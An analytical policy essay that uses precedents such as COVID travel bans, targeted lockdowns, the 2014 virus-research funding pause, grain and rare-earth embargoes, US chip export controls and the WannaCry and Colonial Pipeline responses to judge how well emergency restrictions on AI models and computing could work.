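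Canada barred foreign nationals who had been in southern Africa from 26 November to 18 December, and screened returning Canadians more strictly. In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) estimated what this and earlier restrictions had achieved. They built family trees of the virus from as many as 50,000 genetic sequences at a time to trace where each Canadian outbreak came from. They predicted how many more infections would have arrived without each restriction, and how many further cases those infections would have caused.

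| Canadian restriction | Share of outbreaks traced to the targeted place before the restriction | Diagnoses prevented, as a share of those that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from the United Kingdom, against Alpha (17 days) | 50% | 86% |
| Flights from India, against Delta (157 days) | 95% | 140% |
| Entry from southern Africa, against Omicron (22 days) | 3% | 0.04–0.06% |

The Omicron restrictions prevented only about 660 diagnoses out of some 1.4 million, because most of Canada's Omicron came from the United States. The ban on flights from India helped against Delta because nearly all the early outbreaks had come from there, even though people could still travel through a third country. The ban prevented about 8,100 diagnoses a day in its first ten weeks, but only about 1,500 a day after June, when Delta was arriving from the United States and Europe. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude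 that Canada could have both started and ended the ban earlier, which is a good argument for giving such orders an expiry date.

The researchers' figures for the two flight bans are probably too high. They call them upper bounds, and some of their estimates are hard to reconcile. They estimate that the ban on British flights kept out 724 travellers and 97 separate introductions of Alpha, which would require more than one traveller in eight to have brought in the variant. They also estimate that this 17-day ban delayed the peak of the Alpha wave by 34 days. The delay could be longer than the ban because infections from the earliest arrivals have the most time to spread, but this estimate depends on the same doubtful number of introductions. Even a large correction would not eliminate the very large gap between Delta and Omicron.

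Nobody seems to know how much harm the Omicron bans did. McLaughlin and colleagues list separated families and disrupted supply chains among the harms of travel restrictions in general, but give no figures. According to *Omicron*, Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when the variant was already dominant there. The ban no longer served a purpose by then, but southern Africa had lost three weeks of travel just before Christmas.

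Critics also worried that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting new variants. *Omicron* reports this concern, and McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that fear of restrictions may delay the detection of new variants, but neither tests the idea. Governments do have a reason to conceal variants, because South Africa suffered for a disclosure that helped everyone else, but there is no good evidence that any government has since done so for that reason.

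Even a small effect on reporting could outweigh the benefit of a ban. If cases double every 4.2 days, a country that waits two weeks before announcing a new variant cancels out the whole delay gained from a 90 per cent closure. The rest of the world also loses two weeks of work on tests and vaccines.

The danger that bad findings will go unreported is probably greater for AI. Many laboratories were sequencing the coronavirus, so another country would soon have found Omicron if South Africa had said nothing. A company may be the only organisation able to examine its unreleased model, and after what followed Amazon's report on Fable 5, it may prefer not to report a bad result. Governments could reduce this risk by promising anyone who promptly reports a flaw time to repair it, unless the flaw poses an immediate danger.

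### Targeted and uniform lockdowns

In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) asked whether governments could have saved as many lives by locking down only part of the population. They divided American adults into people aged 20 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 or over. In their simulation, people are susceptible, infected, recovered or dead, and the groups infect each other. The economists searched for the lockdowns that caused the smallest economic loss for a given number of deaths.

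To keep deaths below 0.1 per cent of adults with the same rules for everyone, the government would need a full or partial lockdown for almost a year and a half, at a cost of about 25.9 per cent of one year's economic output. Setting different rules for each age group would cut the cost by roughly a third, to about 17.6 per cent. Nearly all the saving would come from treating the oldest group differently, and separate rules for the young and middle-aged would add little.

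The younger groups still needed some restrictions, because a lockdown leaks. The simulation reduces contacts between two groups as follows:

contacts = normal contacts × (1 − θL₁) × (1 − θL₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the strictness of each group's lockdown, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The researchers set θ, the share of a person's contacts that a full lockdown removes, at 0.75. If only older people are in full lockdown, their contacts with younger people fall to a quarter of normal. If younger people are also locked down as strictly as essential work allows (0.7), those contacts fall to about an eighth, which roughly halves the remaining danger to the old.

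Targeting does so well here because the model's assumptions favour it. An infected person over 65 was about 60 times as likely to die as one aged 20 to 49, so most of the danger fell on a fifth of adults. Keeping that group at home lost little output, since its members earned on average only about a quarter as much as younger adults. A targeted policy could also keep the whole older group from working, while a uniform lockdown had to leave 30 per cent of workers at their jobs. The researchers assumed that people would obey either policy to the same degree. The advantage would presumably shrink if older people living with younger relatives could not keep apart from them. An earlier version of the study, *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* (2020), found that targeting worked best when combined with less mixing between the groups and more testing and isolation.

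The danger from AI misuse is even more concentrated. A tiny share of users cause nearly all of it, and society loses nothing by cutting them off. Targeting should therefore save much more than a third in principle, but attackers are harder to identify than age groups, because they do everything possible to look like ordinary customers, while officials can read a person's age off a document.

The lockdown comparison also suggests targeting protection at those most at risk. Older people needed protection because they were the most likely to die from the virus, though they were no more likely than anyone else to spread it. Similarly, a government could give hospitals and power companies the first repairs and the most help during an AI emergency. It already knows who they are, so it could do this without identifying any attackers.

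### The pause in virus research funding

The closest precedent for pausing AI research also comes from the study of disease. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause covered influenza viruses and those that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The government asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. Laboratories could still study natural strains unless the work was expected to make them more dangerous.

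The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, later let 10 of them resume. The rules allowed exemptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Several of the exempted projects aimed to produce a MERS virus that could infect mice, because ordinary mice do not catch the disease and scientists needed infected animals to test drugs and vaccines. Giving the virus the ability to infect another species made the work risky as well as useful.

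During the pause, officials studied the risks and benefits of such experiments and wrote rules for reviewing them. They lifted the pause in December 2017, when the rules were ready. No one knows whether it prevented an accident. It delayed the remaining projects by up to three years, and it did not cover privately funded laboratories or those abroad.

The exemptions are worth copying in an order to halt AI training, so that work on defences could continue. Officials would have to decide on exemptions within days, because a security team waiting for permission may be racing an attacker. Enforcing the pause by withholding grants would not work for AI, because private companies pay for most of the largest models. A three-year pause would also be far harder to sustain, because a developer not covered by it could train several new generations of models before it ended.

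## What embargoes show about substitution

A pause that covers only some developers lets the others take the paused developers' customers. Trade embargoes have the same weakness, and governments have imposed enough of them for economists to measure it. How well an embargo works depends largely on substitution, which happens when restricted users switch to another supplier, product or method.

A buyer who loses a supplier can buy from someone else, draw on stocks, start producing at home or manage with less:

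shortfall = supply cut off − purchases elsewhere − stocks used − new production − reduced need

These remedies work at different speeds. Stockpiles help immediately but run out. Other sellers can help within weeks if they have spare supply. A new mine or factory takes years to build but may outlast the embargo. An embargo therefore tends to hurt most in its early months, and only if other sellers cannot fill the gap. If it lasts for years, the buyer may no longer need the old supplier.

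### The 1980 grain embargo

On 4 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. After a bad harvest, the Soviet Union had permission to buy 25 million tonnes of American grain that year. Carter blocked 17 million tonnes and let through the 8 million that an earlier agreement guaranteed. Much of the grain was animal feed, so he hoped to cause a meat shortage.

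The Soviet Union imported about 31 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 1980, roughly 6 million less than American officials had expected before the embargo. By that rough count, other sellers replaced almost two-thirds of the grain Carter had blocked. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold grain to the Soviet Union at well above the American price. Some of Argentina's usual customers then bought American grain instead, so the embargo mostly changed who traded with whom.

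Soviet imports rose to about 34 million tonnes the following year, although the embargo was in force for most of that year. By the time President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, the Soviet Union had a five-year agreement to buy at least 4.5 million tonnes a year from Argentina. Carter's embargo temporarily raised the price the Soviet Union paid for grain, and it took away part of American farmers' best export market.

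### The food export bans of 2007–08

Substitution failed in the food crisis of 2007–08 because many exporters restricted sales at once. As grain prices rose, India, Vietnam and other countries limited rice exports to keep rice cheap at home. Countries trade only a small part of the world's rice harvest, so importers had few other suppliers, and some rushed to buy before the next ban. The price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months, to around $1,000 a tonne.

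*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2012) estimates that governments' attempts to protect their own consumers caused about 45 per cent of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and about 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices. These figures also include the effect of tariff cuts by importing countries, which kept food cheap at home but increased demand on the world market.

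Suppose, for example, that a poor harvest means the world must eat 2 per cent less rice, and that people eat 1 per cent less for every 5 per cent rise in price. If everyone faces the same price, it has to rise by 10 per cent. If governments responsible for half of all consumption hold their own prices steady, people elsewhere must eat 4 per cent less, and their price has to rise by 20 per cent instead of 10.

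Rice prices began to fall in May 2008, when traders learned that Japan might release some of its large stocks. Japan did not have to ship the rice to calm the market.

AI companies run their models on a limited number of chips, so simultaneous restrictions could cause a similar shortage. If several governments reserved their data centres for domestic customers during an emergency, a hospital in a country with few data centres would have to compete for the remaining capacity. An order against one model, like the one in June, is much less likely to cause a shortage because its users can spread out across many other models.

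### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as powerful magnets, and in 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quota for the year to about 30,000 tonnes, 40 per cent less than in 2009. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo. By mid-2011, the prices of several rare earths had risen about tenfold or more.

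Buyers of rare earths could not find another large seller, so they used less. Manufacturers recycled polishing powders and designed magnets that needed smaller amounts of the scarcest metals. Smugglers also took rare earths out of China. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Gholz 2014) argues that these adjustments left China with much less power over its customers than its market share suggested. Prices fell steeply after 2011.

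Japan also paid for new supply. Within weeks of the dispute, its government set aside 100 billion yen, then about $1.2 billion, to secure rare earths. In March 2011, a state agency and a trading company agreed to invest $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company. By 2019, China's share of world rare earth mining had fallen to around 60 per cent.

Still, the substitution was incomplete. Molycorp, which had reopened an American mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after the high prices that had justified its investment disappeared. China kept most of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, and when it restricted exports again in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to pause production within weeks. A new supplier therefore needs customers or subsidies that outlast the emergency. Every stage of production also has to move, or the original seller can still cut off the supply.

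### Iraq and the turn to targeted sanctions

The United Nations Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq could not easily switch to other trading partners, because almost every country joined the embargo. It earned most of its foreign income from oil, which left through a few pipelines and on tankers that foreign navies could stop. Its oil production fell by more than 80 per cent.

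The sanctions did not persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait, and a military coalition drove it out in early 1991. The Security Council kept the sanctions until 2003 to force Iraq to disarm. *Containing Iraq* (Lopez and Cortright 2004) argues that they succeeded by depriving the government of the money and equipment it needed to rebuild its weapons. American inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. UN inspectors deserve some of the credit because they had destroyed many weapons in the 1990s.

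Under the sanctions, ordinary Iraqis lost much of their income and public services. The most famous measure of the harm, a 1999 survey, indicated that child mortality had doubled, but this was probably false. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared the survey with later ones, which found no such rise, and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data. The sanctions still did serious harm, but the episode is a reason to distrust estimates of harm from people who want a restriction lifted.

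From late 1996, Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to buy food and medicine, and it sold about $64 billion worth. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that the government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments through this programme. But it had made about $11 billion from smuggling outside the programme, so the humanitarian exemption was the smaller source of illicit income. In 2002, the Security Council loosened the restrictions further by letting in civilian goods without individual approval unless they were on a list of items with possible military uses.

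The UN stopped imposing comprehensive sanctions on new targets after 1994, partly because of what happened in Iraq, and turned to targeted ones, such as freezing officials' bank accounts, forbidding them to travel, or banning trade in weapons or diamonds. These hurt fewer bystanders, but they aren't necessarily better at changing or stopping what the target does.

Drezner's research review, *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011), concluded that targeted sanctions had solved many of the political problems of comprehensive ones, but found no systematic evidence that they got better results from the countries they targeted. Cortright and Lopez, who support targeted sanctions, had conceded in *Smart Sanctions* (2002) that comprehensive measures had the stronger record in the 1990s, because the political effect was greatest where the economic damage was greatest.

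The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, assessed UN targeted sanctions against 23 countries or conflicts (*Targeted Sanctions*, edited by Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016). The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes. They succeeded in constraining what the target could do in a little over a quarter of episodes, and in signalling disapproval about as often. They also had side effects, including more corruption and crime in over two-thirds of episodes.

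These success rates do not prove that comprehensive sanctions would have worked better. Governments choose the type of sanction to suit the case, and they may agree on a comprehensive embargo only when the threat is severe and most countries already support action. The researchers also had to use their own judgment to decide whether sanctions had succeeded, often in cases where military and diplomatic efforts were also under way.

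An emergency restriction on AI mainly tries to constrain people, since few officials expect closing a criminal's account to reform him. The higher success rate is therefore the fairer comparison, but even at that rate, targeted sanctions failed most of the time. The consortium found that arms embargoes worked poorly on their own, while bans on commodities such as diamonds worked well. A weapons buyer has many possible sellers, but a rebel group that depends on diamond sales may have no other source of income. Closing a criminal's account on one AI service is more like an arms embargo because he may be able to switch to another, while revoking a stolen password that an attack depends on is more like a diamond ban if the attacker has no other way in.

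### How long a ban on one model can hold

People who lose access to a hosted model can turn first to other companies' hosted models, unless the government holds those back, as the White House did for a time with GPT-5.6. The government cannot recall open-weight models, so a ban on closed models can deny attackers a capability only until an open-weight model offers it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. The research organisation Epoch AI gives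 its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, for both hacking and a general index that combines many tests.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | When | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
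| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models may have been catching up in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, but the October figure provides no evidence that they still are. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the difference between their latest estimates may not mean much.

A ban can hold for roughly the lag minus the model's age when the ban begins. Fable 5 was three days old at that point, so with a lag of four to seven months, a ban could have kept its hacking abilities from the public until between October 2026 and January 2027, provided that officials also held back every comparable closed model. A ban on a model that had been out for five months might hold for another two months or have no effect.

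The ban could remain effective longer for the most capable models. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

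Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, The Decoder reports. They achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice on the target, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

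Many attackers do not need the strongest model, so a ban may not affect them even on its first day. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and worked out how to exploit the flaws. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

The Soviet Union had to pay Argentina extra for its grain, but someone who switches to a somewhat weaker AI model may pay less than before. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

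AI users can also stockpile. A downloaded model never runs out. Customers can't download a hosted model, but they can keep what it has already produced. An attacker who used Fable 5 in its first three days would have kept a list of any flaws it found, and a rival developer would have kept the answers it had collected for distillation. Delaying a release therefore works better than withdrawing the model later.

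AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar help without safeguards. A ban that also shuts out defenders, as the June order did, wastes some of that time.

### Chip export controls against China

Chips are much harder to replace than models because they can't be downloaded, and few companies can build the factories needed to make the best ones. The US has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, long enough for buyers to try many kinds of substitutes.

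Chinese companies first bought weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed to comply with the rules. According to Capacity Media's *Nvidia CEO*, DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, to develop the model that surprised the industry in early 2025. The United States later banned the H800 too, and Nvidia designed another chip.

Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. In October 2023, the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. This substitution shows up in trade, though some of the chips may have gone on to China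 illegally.

China's own chip production has been slower to help. In July 2025, John Moolenaar, chair of a congressional committee on China, said that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 200,000 AI processors that year, while American companies planned to install more than 14 million. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* points out that the Huawei figure assumes no growth in production from the year before. Moolenaar later wrote that Huawei's recent progress had relied on chips obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would probably be worse, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

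Unlike Moolenaar, who wanted tighter controls, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell to China. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'* reports him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. If those figures are right, Chinese buyers did switch, but the fall doesn't show that they found anything as good, because Nvidia could not legally sell them its best chips. Capacity Media mentions reports that Huawei had failed to persuade several Chinese firms to switch.

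Applications for export licences are better evidence that China still depended on American chips. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Over the six months to May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, but they would be unlikely to apply for millions of chips if Chinese buyers were satisfied with local ones.

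The approvals are a poor measure of how many chips China received. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites reports that no H200 had arrived by May, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned company, or to one from another country under a US arms embargo. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre starts renting them to such customers. Companies also need a licence to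 supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are American and report their shipments.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai trained GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from December 2025, with 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster just under the limit could do that much in about five and a half months:

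4.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 14.7 million seconds, or 170 days

So the rule would hinder a very large training run, but a patient developer could still train a useful model under the limit. Seven hundred and fifty chips would also be far more than enough for a criminal group to run a finished hacking model.

The rule depends on data centres finding out who owns their customers and their customers' customers. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes how hard this can be to police. In 2024, officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, on suspicion of breaking export controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The United States put it on a trade blacklist only in late November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

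The Commerce Department's old advice on cloud services casts doubt on its authority to restrict rentals of computing power, as it did on the Fable 5 order. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had asked Congress for a new law to cover such rentals. The department now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited them all along.

It is too early to know whether the November rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days after it takes effect to get a licence, which is reasonable for a trade rule but far too long for an emergency.

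The controls as a whole have partly worked. Chinese companies want far more American chips than they can get, yet they release open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only months. Without the controls, the gap might be smaller or Chinese companies might serve many more customers, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The United States took three years to clearly close the rental route, so chip controls are better suited to slowing a rival over years than to gaining a few weeks in a crisis.

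### Foreign reactions to the Fable 5 order

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off overnight, which gave them a reason to look for substitutes even after access returned. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, wanted Europe to build its own leading models.

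Those are statements of intention. Shortly before the order, the Commission had announced its plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and AI models, so the order cannot have caused the plan, though it may have won it more support. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. He may well be right, but Cohere competes with Anthropic and would gain if customers agreed.

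Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, predicted that other countries might choose domestic or Chinese open-weight models even if they were worse. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the order, according to *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter. Eleven days after the order, Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described an opening for the company. Zhipu must have been developing GLM-5.2 for months, so the order can only have affected the timing and the sales pitch.

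The newsletter adds that Zhipu's shares closed 33 per cent higher the following Monday. Investors were betting that customers would switch or that the new model was good, and the share price does not show which. Neither CEPA nor the Los Angeles Times identifies a customer that left Anthropic because of the order, or a government that spent money because of it. By contrast, Japan set aside money for new rare-earth supplies within weeks of the 2010 dispute.

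At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick tried to reassure US allies by proposing to give "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw this privilege at will, leaving allies to compete for a place on the list of trusted partners. An ally on the list would need a substitute less urgently, but would still have a reason to pay for one as long as Washington could remove it from the list overnight.

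## What cyber incidents show about disconnecting systems

In a cyberattack, the people who run a computer network may have only minutes to decide what to switch off, and they usually have to decide before they know which machines the attackers have reached. Security teams use the term containment for cutting the connections between machines to stop the damage spreading. They find out what happened afterwards, and they have to disconnect more of the network when they know less at the start.

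Suppose malicious software is spreading through a hospital's 100 computers, ten of which have a flaw that lets it in. Each infection does 50 units of harm, and disconnecting a computer for the day does 1 unit (both figures are invented). If the staff know which ten have the flaw, they can disconnect only those, which does 10 units of harm. If they don't know, each computer has a one-in-ten chance of infection, so leaving it connected does 5 units of harm on average, and they should disconnect all 100. That does 100 units of harm, far less than the 500 from ten infections, but 90 more than if the staff had kept a list of the computers with the flaw.

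In general, disconnecting a system is worthwhile if:

chance that the attack reaches it × harm if it does > harm from disconnecting it

Staff can therefore be right to disconnect many machines even if most turn out to be healthy. Whoever was responsible for the missing list may still deserve blame.

### WannaCry in the English health service

On Friday, 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking users out and demanding payment. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not its specific target. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. WannaCry infected 34 of these trusts and locked staff out of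 their devices, while the other 46 reported disruption without an infection. The ransomware also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

Some of the 46 trusts shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice had not reached them in time. Others disconnected from N3, the broadband network that linked all NHS sites. A third group lost access to patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust that had shut down. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many trusts each explanation covers, and some of the 46 had a few unreported infected devices. The number of uninfected trusts that cut themselves off is therefore uncertain, and probably smaller than 46.

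These trusts had to act before any national body was leading the response. The first trusts reported problems in the late morning, and NHS England's emergency team heard about the attack at 1.06 p.m. NHS England declared a national major incident at 4 p.m. but did not take the lead until 6.45 p.m. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so some hospitals called the police and others called one of two national health bodies. That evening, a security researcher activated a kill switch, which stopped WannaCry from locking any more devices.

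Some of the precautions were useless. Trusts shut down their email, but NHS Digital, the health service's computing agency, found no case of WannaCry spreading through the NHS email system. Shutting down email also made it harder for trusts to get the advice they were waiting for, and staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. Disconnecting from N3 made more sense because WannaCry did spread through that network, but trusts could not have known on Friday afternoon which of the two measures would help.

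NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that about 19,500 were cancelled in total. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. Nobody worked out how much of the disruption came from the infection and how much from the precautions. NHS England found infections in 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1 per cent of all such equipment, but did not count the equipment that hospitals had disconnected to protect it.

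It is also unclear how many infections the precautions prevented. NHS England believed that infections were concentrated in the north, the Midlands and the east because WannaCry reached those regions early on Friday, before the kill switch was activated that evening. Disconnecting at lunchtime may have protected a vulnerable trust elsewhere, or WannaCry might not have reached it before the evening anyway.

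Better information would have made many of the shutdowns unnecessary. Microsoft had released a security update for most of the affected computers in March, and NHS Digital had twice sent alerts asking trusts to install it. A trust that knew it had installed the update on every machine could have stayed connected. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated, and trusts could have isolated those machines in advance.

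But the national bodies had no formal way of checking whether trusts had acted on the alerts, and they held little information about the trusts' equipment. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. When the National Crime Agency began its investigation, it had to collect details of the affected devices from every site. On the day of the attack, the national bodies finally asked each trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the repair.

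### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States. According to written testimony by its chief executive, Joseph Blount, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. A separate network controlled the pipeline, but the two were connected, and the control centre supervisor ordered a complete halt in case the ransomware spread. Employees began the shutdown at about 5.55 a.m., and within 15 minutes they had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline, which served 13 states and Washington, DC.

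The Colonial Pipeline stoppage lasted six days. It affected 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel supply, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. Petrol prices rose, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out. Panic buying caused part of the shortage, as it did with rice in 2008, so the lost deliveries alone would have done less harm. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control network.

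Blount's defence was that he could not have known this at the time. He told a House committee that you shut the pipeline down "if you even think there is even a one percent chance" that criminals could take it over (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Taken literally, a 1 per cent chance would justify a six-day stoppage under the rule above only if a takeover would do at least 100 times as much harm as the stoppage. If the only harm from a takeover were the closure of the pipeline, and each day of closure did the same harm, the takeover would have to close it for at least 600 days.

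The decision to close the pipeline was easier to justify than the slogan. The attackers were already inside a connected network, so the supervisor had reason to think the chance of a takeover was well above 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the six-day stoppage would be justified if a takeover would have closed the pipeline for 60 days. A long closure also does more harm per day than a short one, because fuel stocks run out. A takeover could also have caused a spill or an explosion. Nobody knew at 5.55 a.m. that the stoppage would last six days, and closing the pipeline for long enough to check the control network was clearly sensible.

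Restarting the pipeline was harder than shutting it down. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, Colonial ran some segments by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring. Executives judged that paying the ransom and restarting with computerised controls would be faster. Fortune (2021) reported that they paid the criminals millions of dollars for a tool to unlock the company's files. Bloomberg reported at the time that the tool was so slow that Colonial also restored its systems from its own backups.

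If Colonial had been able to separate its two networks and show that nothing had crossed between them, it could have switched off the office computers and kept pumping fuel. With more trained staff, it could have delivered more fuel under manual control while it checked. Both options required preparation before the attack, and neither was available at 5.55 a.m., so the supervisor took the only precaution left and shut down the pipeline.

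### Orders against a single product

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to protect their computers. Several of its emergency directives have told them to disconnect one product while leaving the rest of their networks running. In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, had hidden malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. On 13 December, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a range of Orion versions immediately and to report by noon the next day.

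CISA told agencies that had the skills to copy the affected computers' memory before switching the machines off, since shutting them down could have destroyed evidence. Five days later, it published a shorter list of the versions that contained the malicious code and cleared the others. CISA acted sensibly under uncertainty by starting with every version that might be dangerous and narrowing the order as soon as it knew more.

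The opposite happened with Ivanti, which makes devices that let staff reach their employer's network from elsewhere. On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered agencies to protect these devices against newly discovered flaws, but let them keep the devices connected. Attackers then found ways around the protections. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave all agencies until the end of 2 February to disconnect the devices. Officials had identified about 15 agencies that used them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024).

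Attackers also broke into CISA's own systems. A letter from Senator Chuck Grassley dates the intrusion to 23–26 January, after the milder order and before the stricter one. CISA took two systems offline, and a source told The Record that the attackers had compromised two that held information about American infrastructure and the security plans of chemical plants. The first order was too weak to protect even the agency that wrote it. The remedy was to stop all use of the product, which CISA could do without changing anything else on the network.

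The table compares these orders with one from March 2021 about Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed how agencies responded to the SolarWinds and Exchange orders.

| Product | When agencies had to disconnect it | Conditions for using it again | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | Immediately | Investigate the network, rebuild the system, change passwords and install a version that the National Security Agency had checked | A CISA official said most affected agencies had completed the steps |
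| Microsoft Exchange (2021) | Only if they could not install the repair by the deadline | Install the repair | All 23 agencies that GAO examined reported repairing or disconnecting their servers |
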